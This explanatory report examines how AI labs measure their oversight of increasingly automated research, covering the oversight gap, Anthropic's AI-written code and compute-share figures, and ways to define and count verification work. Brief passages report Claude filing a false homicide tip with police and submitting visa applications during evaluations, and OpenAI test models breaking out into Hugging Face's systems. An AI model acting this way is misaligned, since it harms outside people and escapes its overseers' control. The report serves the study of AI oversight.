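# Measuring how well AI labs understand what they build

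## What it means for a lab to understand what it builds

An AI lab is a company or research organisation that trains artificial intelligence models, such as the language models behind Claude and ChatGPT. A model learns most of its behaviour from data, so the people who train it have never understood it the way a programmer understands an ordinary program. In the last two years, staff may also have come to know less about the work itself, because AI systems now write half or more of the new code at some leading labs and carry out many of the experiments. Researchers and a few labs have begun to propose ways to measure the problem. Some measure the effort a lab puts into verification, which means finding out whether a system, an experiment or a piece of code is what its makers think it is. Others try to test directly whether the people at the lab understand what they have made.

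### How a lab makes a model

Anthropic's essay on its own AI development, *When AI builds itself*, divides the work of building a leading model into two broad kinds. Engineers write the code, set up the computing infrastructure and oversee the training. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and choose what to try next.

Training turns code and data into a model. A program feeds text through a very large set of numbers and repeatedly adjusts them to predict the text better. The finished numbers are the model. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, divides training into two stages in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. During pretraining, which produces a raw model, the lab tracks a single number, the loss, which falls as the model gets better at predicting text. In reinforcement learning, the lab then rewards successful attempts at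 tasks to teach the model, among other things, to solve science problems, write code and act as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

Much smaller work surrounds a training run. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into four activities: generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments (including writing code and collecting data), running the experiments while watching for signs of failure, and analysing the results. Before release, the lab runs evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do. It may also put the model to work among its own staff before the public can use it, which is called internal deployment.

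Agents now take part in much of this. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor. People at Anthropic wrote their code by hand until 2023, then began copying short snippets from chatbots. From 2025 agents edited whole files, and by the middle of 2026 they ran code themselves and handed hours of work to other agents. Anthropic found that in engineering, staff could set a goal and leave Claude to find the method. In research, Claude could run a well-specified experiment at least as well as a skilled person, but it was much worse than people at judging which goals were worth pursuing.

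In one example of how far the delegation can go, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-size production models.

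### Code, process and model

Staff at a lab that works this way need to understand three things. For the code and the experiments, they need to know what a change to a program does, what an experiment tested, and whether its result supports the conclusion. For the research process as a whole, they need to know which agents are at work and with what permissions, who decides on the next training run, and where in the process somebody would notice a mistake. They also need to understand the trained model, whose behaviour nobody wrote down. They can study it only by testing it or by examining its internal workings, as interpretability researchers do.

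A lab can know one of these without knowing the others. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, staff knew which step had gone wrong and which jobs were failing, but not what in the software was causing the crashes. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computing cluster, and in about two hours Claude had traced the crashes to one obscure debugging setting, reproduced them and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that the same job would normally take two to three days of work.

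Engineers can understand their code and still be surprised by the model's behaviour. In October 2026, *The Wire* (2026), AI Forecast Ledger's digest of archived news items, carried press coverage of an Anthropic report on things Claude had done during evaluations and internal use that staff had not intended. Claude had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide and submitted incomplete visa applications through a State Department website. An engineer can learn exactly what task an evaluation sets by reading its code, but the code doesn't show that the model will decide to file a real form. Anthropic responded by cutting its internal evaluations off from the live internet, which suggests that staff had been surprised by the process as well as the model.

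A lab can also know something about a model without knowing the code. Kaplan notes that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Such a forecast extends a measured curve, so it would work just as well if agents had written the whole training program and no person had read it. But this knowledge is narrow, because pretraining loss does not reflect what the model learns in reinforcement learning.

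### What an indicator can count

The available indicators also measure different things. Some measure the resources used, such as chip time, staff hours, and the days between the end of training and release. Others measure checking, such as the share of code changes that a person reviewed or the number of agent actions that a monitor examined. A few measure demonstrated understanding, where someone gets something right that would be hard to get right otherwise. For example, an engineer might explain a piece of software to outsiders without AI help, as in a proposed comprehension audit, or a team might predict what a model will do before anyone runs the test.

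The central difficulty is that resources are the easiest of these to count but the weakest evidence of understanding. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". But when the company published a one-week snapshot of its own compute, it warned that safety research usually needs far less compute than frontier training, so safety's share of compute cannot represent the whole safety effort (IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026, a Chinese news report).

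Even a perfect count of resources would not show how well a lab understands what it builds. Imagine two labs that each use 5% of their compute for evaluations. At one, researchers read the results, find something they cannot explain and hold back a release. At the other, the tests run automatically every night and nobody reads the output. Counts of how often people check the work are better evidence, but they have a similar weakness, since an approval looks the same in the records whether the reviewer read the change or only clicked the button.

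The fourteen metrics that Chan and colleagues propose support this. They rate three as relatively straightforward for a company to track: the number of researchers, the distribution of compute, and compute spending as a share of all research spending. They treat the two compute metrics as informative only about the extent of automation, not about oversight. The metric they describe as directly tracking the oversight gap is a retrospective count of defects in AI-generated work, sorted by how closely people had overseen it. They expect this count to take more effort than any other oversight metric they recommend to companies.

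A proxy metric, something easy to count that stands in for something hard to observe, is therefore unavoidable for now, and the danger is forgetting that it is only a proxy. The research group Epoch AI uses the term "streetlighting" for the tempting habit of extrapolating from whatever is easiest to measure. The term appears in its *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a proposal to list the tasks of AI research one by one, modelled on the US government's catalogue of occupations.

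### The oversight gap

Chan and colleagues (March 2026) offer the most developed framework for relating these quantities. They define an actor as having oversight of AI research and development to the extent that it understands the process and exercises informed control over it to get the outputs it wants, for instance by reviewing AI-generated work for errors. By this definition, a person who approves code without understanding it is not overseeing it.

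Four terms follow. Oversight demand is how much oversight the research process needs. Oversight capacity is the ability to provide it, which includes expertise as well as staff time and monitoring tools. Oversight achieved is what the lab actually does. The oversight gap is a subtraction:

oversight gap = oversight demand − oversight achieved

The formula leaves out capacity. Capacity limits what a lab can achieve, but a lab with capable reviewers and good tools may still skip the review because it costs money or because people are careless. Chan and colleagues look at changes in demand instead of trying to fix its absolute level, because people disagree about how much speed or money a given degree of assurance is worth. The framework is therefore better suited to showing that a gap is growing than to showing that one has closed.

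As a hypothetical example, suppose a lab's agents produce 1,000 code changes a week that should be read carefully. The staff could read 800 but read only 600. Demand is 1,000, capacity is 800, oversight achieved is 600, and the gap between demand and oversight achieved is 400. If the agents triple their output and nothing else changes, the gap grows to 2,400. If the lab then adds an automated reviewer that properly reviews another 2,200 changes, the gap falls to 200, half its original size.

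Automation can widen or narrow the gap. Agents that take over routine coding could narrow it by leaving researchers more time for oversight, although they may use that time to make models more capable instead. Agents also leave logs and written reasoning that are easier to audit than a person's private thinking, and a lab can monitor them continuously, which would be neither practical nor acceptable with employees. They may also come to make fewer mistakes than people do. Chan and colleagues compare this automation to high-level programming languages, which let developers write more complex software than they could in machine code and still have it behave roughly as they intended.

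Some evidence supports this side. Anthropic looked back at past incidents on claude.ai and found that an automated Claude review of every code change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them. Existing checks had missed these bugs, so catching a third is a real gain, but the other two thirds would still have gone through. In the illustration above, an automated reviewer of that quality could not count as doing the job properly. Anthropic also found that its staff correct Claude or take over from it less and less often. That could mean that the work has improved, and the company has other evidence that it has, but staff would also step in less if they had stopped looking closely.

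Automated research may produce results that people find hard to follow and errors they find hard to spot. Agents work fast and generate more experiments, code and decisions to review. A lab may employ fewer researchers, and those who remain may lose the detailed knowledge that comes from doing the work by hand. If progress speeds up, each decision to train or release a model also carries higher stakes. In a remark Anthropic published, one of its employees said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

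The strain has first become visible in human review. In June 2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* described review as already the constraint inside the company. A study in the AI Forecast Ledger digest found that human review absorbed the efficiency gains from coding agents more generally. For oversight, a bottleneck is the better outcome, because it means work is waiting for someone to check it. A lab can remove the bottleneck by reviewing faster or by reviewing less, and its output figures would rise either way.

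### Anthropic's figures on AI-written code and AI-led research

The question became pressing in 2026 because AI's share of the work had risen quickly at Anthropic, the only lab that has published detailed figures. Before February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80%. In October the company reported in its stock market prospectus that Claude had made over 90% of code contributions in September (Montoro, 2026, *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*).

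The volume of code rose even faster. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity and not quality. The prospectus put the third-quarter figure at more than 45 times the 2024 level, but Montoro points out that the company does not specify what counts as a contribution. The more than fivefold jump between the two quarters might reflect agents taking on much more work or a different way of counting, and the published figures are not enough to tell which.

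If the multiple is roughly right, an engineer who needed one hour a day in 2024 to read all the code produced under their direction would now need 45 hours a day.

The other headline figure concerns research as a whole. In September 2026 the company published Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers AI-led research, the oversight of agents and the allocation of compute. It estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" has a technical meaning here. It is level 4 on a scale that Epoch AI had drawn up in June:

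| Level | Division of the work |
|---|---|
| 0 | AI adds nothing |
| 1, marginal | AI helps now and then with lookups, brainstorming or polishing; the way of working stays the same |
| 2, assists | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task; a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3, collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction; a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
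| 4, leads | AI completes most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5, autonomous | AI does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement |

According to IT之家, Anthropic drew a sample of about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 headings, of which 378 were task categories at the finest level. Claude then investigated how the company carries out each kind of task and how much of it AI does. A separate Claude model judged the automation levels, rating more than 90% of the work at level 3 or higher and none at level 5.

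Several features of this method affect how much we can conclude from the 26% figure. Claude models both gathered the evidence about Claude and graded it, so any error they share would go uncorrected. Epoch AI calls its own ratings quite subjective, and the line between "collaborates" and "leads" depends on how closely a person directs the work, which written records may not capture well. Over 90% of the work is at level 3 or above and 26% is at level 4, so roughly two thirds is one level below the threshold. A modest change in habits across many categories could therefore raise the figure very quickly, and the rise from under 1% may partly reflect such a change. Anyone producing such a figure should also state how the categories are weighted, because shares of task types, staff hours and important decisions can differ widely.

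The 26% mainly measures automation. At Level 4, a person still supervises, corrects and approves the work, but a task gets that rating whether or not the person understands what they are approving.

In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an outside view, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on staff interviews and about 11 weeks of access to internal data. According to the Associated Press reporters Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that much of the speed-up came from AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers cannot fully retrace the estimate. Still, an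 estimated doubling of pace alongside a 45-fold rise in code suggests that code volume is a poor measure of progress.

Anthropic considers drastically faster progress close at hand, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a rule for doing so. Labs would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements and, in Kaplan's summary, commit not to cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. Labs can already measure loss, but the rule also requires a measure of understanding that a lab could fail.

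## Deciding which work counts as verification

Every figure for how much effort a lab puts into checking its work is a fraction of some larger amount of compute, staff time or money, and someone has to choose the numerator and denominator before counting. *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a figure from Anthropic's snapshot of 13 to 20 July. The numerator is safety work, only some of which is checking, and the denominator is research compute, which leaves out the chips that serve customers. The 6% is therefore not the share of Anthropic's total computing power that goes to checking models.

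### Verification and safety research

Verification is work that answers whether a system is what its makers think it is. Safety research is work that aims to make models less dangerous or easier to check. Capabilities research is work that makes models more capable, whatever the researchers intended. One project can fit all three definitions, so the three shares of a lab's effort need not add up to 100%.

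With each model release, Anthropic gives the new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged roughly a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. This test is verification because staff learn from it how much of one part of their research the model could do, though it does nothing by itself to make the model safer. Anthropic's agent-run project on weak models supervising strong ones was safety research, but hardly any of it was verification, because the agents were inventing and trying out supervision methods and nobody was checking a particular Claude model.

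Much verification is unrelated to safety in the usual sense. A researcher may rerun a colleague's experiment because the result looked too good, or review a change to the program that loads training data. Training a model to refuse requests for weapon designs is safety research, but it involves little checking until someone tests whether the refusals hold. The share of work devoted to safety can therefore be larger or smaller than the share devoted to verification.

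### The published definitions

The most detailed public definitions cover capabilities research rather than verification. They come from proposals for "pacing" (slowing AI development) that would limit the compute labs use to make models more capable.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, define capabilities compute as compute used for anything with "any positive capabilities effects", including work that also improves safety. This mainly covers experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and running models inside the company to support any of these. They worry that a cap on capabilities research would achieve little if a lab could make the same gains with compute it labels as something else. They admit that a precise definition is hard to give, but think the exact wording matters little as long as it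 prevents this.

Taken literally, the rule would exclude almost all work from verification, because even a reviewer who catches a bug in a training program has helped to produce a better model. Dean and Larsen set looser standards for the remaining categories. Other research may have "minimal" effects on capabilities, and internal use of models counts as safety compute if it has no "significant" effects on them. A lab that adopted the proposal would have to pick a threshold between "any" and "significant", and two labs could pick different ones in good faith.

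In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) set requirements for a definition. Limiting the activities it covers should substantially slow AI progress, even when companies adjust or relabel their work to escape it. Reasonable experts should also mostly agree on how to classify an activity, even where they disagree about how useful it is. They point out that counting all of a company's work as capabilities would meet these requirements. They prefer a narrower definition because it leaves companies free to spend compute on safety and to give outsiders access to models, which spreads both power and information about what the models can do. If the narrower definition proved too hard to apply, its exemptions for narrow safety work or narrow product development could be removed.

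Westover and Sheffield count doubtful cases as capabilities work, because a cap that misses productive work may not slow anything, while one that covers some harmless work by mistake wastes part of a lab's allowance. They also treat activities that use little compute as negligible.

The policy think tank IFP classifies research by risk. It proposes to specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks, set thresholds, and encourage labs that pass a threshold to move resources to other work, such as spreading existing AI capabilities more widely or making further automation safer. Two experiments that improved models equally could then be classified differently if only one carried a severe risk.

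EconoTimes gives Anthropic's September figure of 6% for safety work without defining the term, so readers can't tell from the percentage alone whether it includes interpretability, misuse classifiers or refusal training. The same snapshot put AI-driven research at about 12% of research compute. The two shares may overlap, since an experiment in which agents study a safety problem could belong to both. Wheatley says one purpose of the compute figures is to see how developers' focus changes over time. Almost any definition will work for tracking a single lab if the lab keeps it fixed, but comparing labs requires them to use the same definition.

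None of these definitions can be used directly to measure a verification share. The compute left after subtracting capabilities research includes customer service and product work as well as checking. Classification errors also distort a small category more than a large one. Suppose a lab uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and 4% for other research, and wrongly counts two percentage points of the first as the second. The capabilities figure falls by about 3%, from 64 to 62, while the other figure rises by half, from 4 to 6. For the same reason, small workloads are negligible for a cap on capabilities research but matter for a verification share. A project that used 0.5% of this lab's compute would make up an eighth of a 4% verification share.

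Counting doubtful work as verification makes a lab look more careful than it is, while excluding it understates the lab's effort and may discourage projects that are only partly for verification. Overstating is the worse error when a company gains from a high figure, as it would under a rule that reserves compute for safety, one of the uses Anthropic discussed. A strict definition is therefore the better default, with doubtful work reported separately so that readers can see how much it would add to the total.

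### Hard cases

**Dangerous-capability evaluations** test whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They are plainly verification, but if a lab later trains on the model's successful attempts, the evaluation has also generated training data. Generating training data is at the core of Dean and Larsen's capabilities category. They single out customer use that feeds back into training, and a lab can treat evaluations the same way. Anthropic's speed-up test is purely verification as long as staff only read the score and don't use the faster code.

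**Interpretability that speeds up training** is harder to classify. A team might find that part of a network contributes nothing, and engineers might then remove it and train the next model more cheaply. Under the any-effect rule, the project is capabilities research, although nobody could have known that when the work began. It still counts toward a verification share, because the team found out how the model works. The lab can report the project under both headings if it doesn't present them as parts of one total. If it does, it has to say whether it classifies projects by their plans or their outcomes, and whether it revises past figures.

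**Training that makes a model both safer and more useful** changes the model without finding anything out about it, so only the tests along the way count as verification. Whether the training counts as safety research matters a great deal, because training runs use so much compute. If the lab with 64% of its compute in capabilities and 4% in safety reclassified ten points of capabilities compute as safety because those runs also taught the model to refuse dangerous requests, its safety share of research compute would rise from 5.9% to 20.6%. Dean and Larsen's rule would keep all ten points in capabilities, and Westover and Sheffield's treatment of doubtful cases suggests the same.

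**Classifiers that block misuse** are models that screen customers' requests and the responses they receive. Running them is a safeguard rather than verification, because they check customers' conduct and not whether the lab understands its own model. Testing them does count as verification. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company built an automated system for red-teaming, which means attacking one's own defences to find weak points, and compared it with its bug bounties, which reward outsiders for finding ways past its biological-weapons classifiers. The numerator should include the compute for that comparison but not the compute for screening ordinary conversations.

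**Monitoring of internal agents** is technically similar to misuse screening, but it counts as verification because staff use it to find out whether their research process is running as they believe. It has no obvious place in Dean and Larsen's published categories, whose safeguard heading covers misuse monitors. A strict reader could even call it support for capabilities research, since a lab might be unwilling to run its agents without monitoring. The compute required also grows with the number of agents, so a lab can double its monitoring compute and still watch the same fraction of the agents' activity.

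Whether **ordinary debugging** counts as verification matters most for figures on staff time. An engineer investigating why a program crashes is literally checking whether the code is what its makers think it is, so a lab that counted all such hours would report a very large verification share. A workable rule is to count work as verification only if the lab could have skipped it and still had something to release. Labs can't skip repairing a crashed training job, so that counts as production. Investigating a program that runs normally but may be giving wrong results counts as verification. Monitoring the loss to steer a training run is also production, whereas testing whether the finished model deceives people is verification.

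### How one disclosure gives 4, 6, 8 or 11 percent

Dean and Larsen illustrate their proposal with a hypothetical lab that is not slowing down. It uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research, 19% for serving customers, 4% for safeguard classifiers and 4% for other research, while 7% sits idle. Another 2% serves customers but also contributes to training, for instance because the lab trains on the conversations. Dean and Larsen describe this 2% as a subset of customer use, but the figures add up to 100% only if it is counted separately from the 19%. Adding it to the 64% gives their stated capabilities total of 66%.

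There are at least four correct ways to calculate this lab's "safety share". Other research is 4% of all compute, or 5.9% of research compute (4 out of 68). Adding the classifiers raises the share to 8% of all compute, or 11.1% of research and classifier compute combined (8 out of 72).

The choice also affects how the figure changes. Suppose the lab's customer traffic doubles and the lab buys enough chips to serve the new customers and screen them at the same rate, with everything else unchanged. Separately, in the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*) give figures for a lab that has slowed down. It spends 19% of its compute on capabilities research, 51% on customers, and 11% each on classifiers and other research.

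| "Safety share" | Original lab | Traffic doubles | Slowed-down lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other research, out of all compute | 4% | 3.2% | 11% |
| Other research, out of research compute | 5.9% | 5.9% | 36.7% |
| Other research and classifiers, out of all compute | 8% | 9.6% | 22% |
| Other research and classifiers, out of research and classifiers | 11.1% | 15.8% | 53.7% |

In both published allocations, classifiers use about a fifth as much compute as customers do, so any share with classifiers in the numerator depends partly on sales. When traffic doubles, one share falls by a fifth and another rises by two fifths, even though researchers do nothing differently.

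Slowing down raises all four shares, and the share of research compute rises about sixfold. Some of that rise comes from the drop in total research compute. If capabilities research had dropped to 19% while other research stayed at 4%, the share would still have tripled, to 17.4% (4 out of 23). The balance between building models and making them safe would really have changed, but the amount of safety work would not have increased. Telling whether a lab is doing more safety work also requires the absolute amount.

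Other choices matter less for this lab. Leaving out idle chips raises the 4% to 4.3%, and counting customer use that feeds back into training as research lowers the 5.9% to 5.7%. Whether to count the compute a lab owns or the compute it uses could matter far more. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) covers five of the largest AI developers and distinguishes the compute each uses from the compute it owns, because some rely mainly on rented capacity. A lab that rented most of its chips could report a very large share by dividing all its safety compute by only the compute it owned.

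None of the four figures measures the lab's verification share. Dean and Larsen count evaluations as internal use of models, which they split between capabilities and safety, so both categories include some checking. If half of the other research were evaluation and interpretability, and a twentieth of the capabilities research were checking results, verification would make up 5.2% of all compute, with 2% from the other research and 3.2% from capabilities research. If capabilities research included no checking, the total would be 2%.

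### What a definition must state

Two labs' figures are comparable only if each lab states:

- the resource and the period, since a week of heavy training and a week of release testing would give different shares;
- whether the numerator is verification, safety research or both, and which activities it includes;
- how much of an effect on capabilities disqualifies a project, and whether the lab judges this from the plan or the outcome;
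- whether a project with two purposes counts in full, in part or not at all;
- whether the denominator is the compute the lab uses or the compute it owns, and whether it includes customer service, classifiers and idle chips.

Labs that prefer different headline figures can still publish the separate amounts, so readers can calculate any share they like. Even then, two labs may apply the same words differently without intending to mislead. Dean and Larsen suggest that each disclosure describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the lab classed as non-capabilities work, with each project's chance of selection proportional to its compute. Outsiders could then see where each lab had drawn the line in practice. The labs could also publish how they classified the same set of hard cases, including any they counted as capabilities research, which the sample would leave out.

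## Measuring the share of computing power

A lab that has settled its definitions can calculate its compute shares from records of what its chips did. Dean and Larsen give a detailed public procedure for this. The lab logs every workload, meaning any job that occupies chips, from a months-long training run to the answer to one customer's question. It then converts its different chips to one unit, classifies the work, estimates how much capacity sat idle, and publishes the shares for a stated period. Dean and Larsen designed the procedure to measure capabilities research, but a lab can calculate its verification share from the same records if it also labels verification work.

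### Logging each workload

Every entry in the log needs the chip-hours used, the type of chip and the time window. The other details depend on the kind of work:

| Workload | Who ran it | What else the lab records |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner of the job | Code and datasets; the agent that started the job, if any; workloads and agents that the job started |
| Serving customers | Customer's account or access key | Model; amount of text; transcript; whether the text feeds into training |
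| Running models inside the company | Internal access key | Model; amount of text; transcript; whether the text feeds into training; research jobs launched |
| Monitoring | Owner of the monitor | Model; amount of text; transcript; the workloads it monitors |

The lab leaves out the transcript where it has promised not to retain the text.

Links between jobs matter because agents now start so many jobs. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to find out whether a model hides its mistakes, and the agent launches 200 small experiments. Without a link back to the request, the log lists 200 jobs under the agent's name, and nobody can tell what they were for.

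An early sign of this problem is a growing amount of compute under shared accounts or with no stated purpose. Reporting this compute as its own category is safer than spreading it across the other categories in proportion to their size. Spreading it assumes that badly recorded jobs resemble well recorded ones, but quick, exploratory jobs probably have the worst records, and some kinds of research rely on them more than others.

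The lab also has to decide whose chips to log. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude through their own cloud services, and Epoch AI estimates that these services used roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Anthropic pays for those chips but may not be able to move them to research. Including them lowers the share of total compute that goes to each kind of research, but doesn't change how research compute is split between safety and capabilities.

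### Converting chips to one unit

A new chip can do several times as much work in an hour as an old one, so a lab needs a common unit. The usual one is the H100-equivalent, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's conversion compares the chips' rated speeds in 8-bit operations per second. The H100 is rated at 1,979 trillion. Amazon's Trainium2 is rated at 1,299 trillion, so it counts as 0.66 of an H100, and Nvidia's newer GB200 counts as 2.53.

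The choice of unit can change the answer a great deal. Suppose that in one week a lab's capabilities research takes 8 million hours on GB200s and its safety research takes 1 million hours on H100s. Epoch AI also estimates the electricity each chip needs, including its share of the surrounding equipment, at 1,453 watts for an H100 and 2,090 for a GB200. The lab could then report any of these figures:

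| Unit | Safety share of research compute |
|---|---|
| Raw chip-hours | 11.1% |
| Electricity | 8.0% |
| H100-equivalent hours | 4.7% |

All three calculations are correct, but the first does not account for capabilities researchers having the faster chips. A lab that counted raw chip-hours could replace every chip used for capabilities research with a faster one and report no change. Dean and Larsen therefore want each disclosure to include the conversion ratios. If the lab also publishes its raw hours by type of chip, readers can redo the calculation.

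A chip's rated speed is also an imperfect basis for conversion. Chips rarely reach it, and a faster processor helps less when a job spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. This is often the case when running a finished model, which is the main work in many evaluations. Converting by rated speed may therefore overstate how much useful work an evaluation got out of a new chip.

### Classifying the work

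A large lab runs far too many jobs for people to classify each one. Dean and Larsen propose a mix of AI and human classification. For example, a model could read each job's log entry, code and transcript and assign a category, and people could then check a sample.

Program and dataset names are a poor guide to a job's purpose. One sample entry in Dean and Larsen's illustration is a research job that runs a program called evals.py on a dataset called rl-envs-v2, which sounds like a set of reinforcement learning tasks. The job might be testing a model or producing attempts for the next model to learn from. To tell which, a reviewer has to find out where the output went.

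The reviewers should draw their sample in proportion to compute, because a sample drawn job by job would consist mostly of tiny jobs that hardly affect the total. They can then use the errors they find to correct the machine's figure:

corrected share = (machine's share − f) ÷ (1 − f − m)

Here f is the fraction of compute used for other research that the machine wrongly labels as safety research, and m is the fraction of safety compute that it misses. If f is 3%, m is 10% and the machine reports a safety share of 8.2%, then the corrected share is 6%.

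The accuracy of the correction depends on the size of the sample used to estimate f. Suppose the reviewers checked 300 randomly chosen chip-hours of other research and found that the machine had mislabelled nine. The true value of f could then easily be anywhere from 1.6% to 5.6%, which puts the corrected safety share between about 3% and 7.5%. The reviewers would have to check thousands of chip-hours to tell whether a rise from 6% to 7% was real or due to chance.

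A sudden jump in the shares after an update to the classifying model suggests that the update caused the jump, rather than a change in the work. The lab can test this by running the new classifier on old logs. A slower drift may mean that staff have learned which project descriptions get the safety label, and only reviewers who look at the code and data are likely to notice that.

### Estimating idle capacity

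Dean and Larsen define idle compute as chips that are switched off or not in use, such as spares kept for failures, machines under repair and new racks that have not started work. The simplest way to estimate it is to subtract the hours recorded in the log from the hours available. A fleet equal to one million H100s has 168 million H100-equivalent hours available in a week. If 156 million of them appear in the log, the remaining 12 million, or about 7%, were idle.

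This method counts every job missing from the log as idle time. Electricity use offers a check, because busy chips draw much more power than idle ones. If the idle share rises while power use stays flat, the log is probably incomplete.

The lab can also compare its total with an estimate that doesn't use the log. Epoch AI makes such estimates from outside the companies. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, it estimated 1.74 million H100-equivalents from electrical capacity and 1.64 million from spending on cloud services. For the end of 2024, the same methods gave 384,000 and 506,000, so the second estimate was about a third higher. A lab has its own bills, so its two totals should be much closer. If they aren't, the unexplained compute could be several times larger than the compute for its whole safety effort.

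Chips can also sit idle during a job. A researcher might reserve a thousand chips overnight for a program that spends half the night waiting for data. A log of reserved hours would count all thousand as working all night, so the lab should state whether it counts reserved hours or busy ones. If a lab switches on a new building of chips on a Thursday, it should count those chips only from Thursday, or they will appear idle earlier in the week.

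### Reporting the result

Dean and Larsen suggest a disclosure every two weeks, covering that period. Besides the shares, it would describe the method, any unresolved discrepancies and the estimated error rate. An outside auditor would check it. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) explains that this means looking for hidden compute as well as checking the stated allocation.

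Dean and Larsen believe that extra auditing measures could limit the measurement error to about 6%, even if a company were trying to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, the error could exceed all the compute their example lab uses for non-capabilities research. A procedure precise enough to enforce a limit on capabilities research may therefore be too imprecise to measure how much compute goes to verification.

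### Anthropic's figures for one week in July

According to IT之家, Anthropic's snapshot of 13 to 20 July 2026 put safety work at 6% of research compute, which the company considers a conservative estimate. The figure excludes work that advanced both capabilities and safety, as well as the compute that runs safety classifiers. Leaving out the dual-purpose work is similar to what Westover and Sheffield recommend for doubtful cases.

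Anthropic cautions that safety research often needs much less compute than frontier training, which limits what readers can infer from the 6%. A team might spend months studying the internals of one finished model on a few chips, while a single training run uses thousands. A low compute share is therefore weak evidence that a lab neglects safety. A rising share is also ambiguous, because researchers could have started more projects or chosen ones that need more compute.

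News reports disagree about what a second figure from the same snapshot, 12%, measures. EconoTimes reports it as the share of research compute that went to AI-driven research, while IT之家 reports it as the share of AI-driven research compute that went to safety. If EconoTimes is right, the figure doesn't show how much of the AI-driven research was safety work. If IT之家 is right, safety's share of AI-driven research compute was twice its 6% share of research compute overall. AI-driven research could then have used at most half of all research compute, because otherwise its safety work alone would exceed 6% of the total.

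Both readings have some support. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic discussed limiting the share of compute available to AI research agents, and such a limit would require the figure described by the first reading. But IT之家 reports that Anthropic called the shares conservative because they left out work with two purposes, an explanation that makes sense for both figures only if both measure safety. The meaning of the 12% is unsettled, so any comparison that uses it should give both readings.

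### OpenAI's 20% overhead

In August 2026 OpenAI published a larger number that is easy to mistake for a better version of Anthropic's 6%. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had begun running a new monitoring system on its riskiest work, which uses extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored work uses. OpenAI introduced it after models under test broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code.

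An overhead compares the cost of monitoring with the cost of the monitored work. If that work uses 100 units of compute, monitoring uses another 20, and its share of the combined 120 is 16.7%. The share of all research compute also depends on how much of the research OpenAI monitors:

| Research compute covered by monitoring | Monitoring's share of all research compute |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 9.1% |
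| 100% | 16.7% |

These figures assume that all the monitored work is research. Constantin does not give the fraction covered, so the overhead alone is not enough to determine which row is closest.

The two companies' numbers also cover different activities. OpenAI's overhead counts the computing power used to monitor work as it happens and leaves out safety research, such as interpretability. Anthropic's 6% is the share of computing power used for safety research and leaves out safety classifiers. OpenAI could double its safety research without changing the overhead. If its engineers found a monitor that caught just as much with less computing power, the overhead would fall but the work would be just as safe.

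### OpenAI's 2023 pledge

OpenAI had pledged the same percentage to safety in July 2023, when it set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The pledge was for 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured to date. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune, citing unnamed sources, reported the same month that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never supplied the promised amount.

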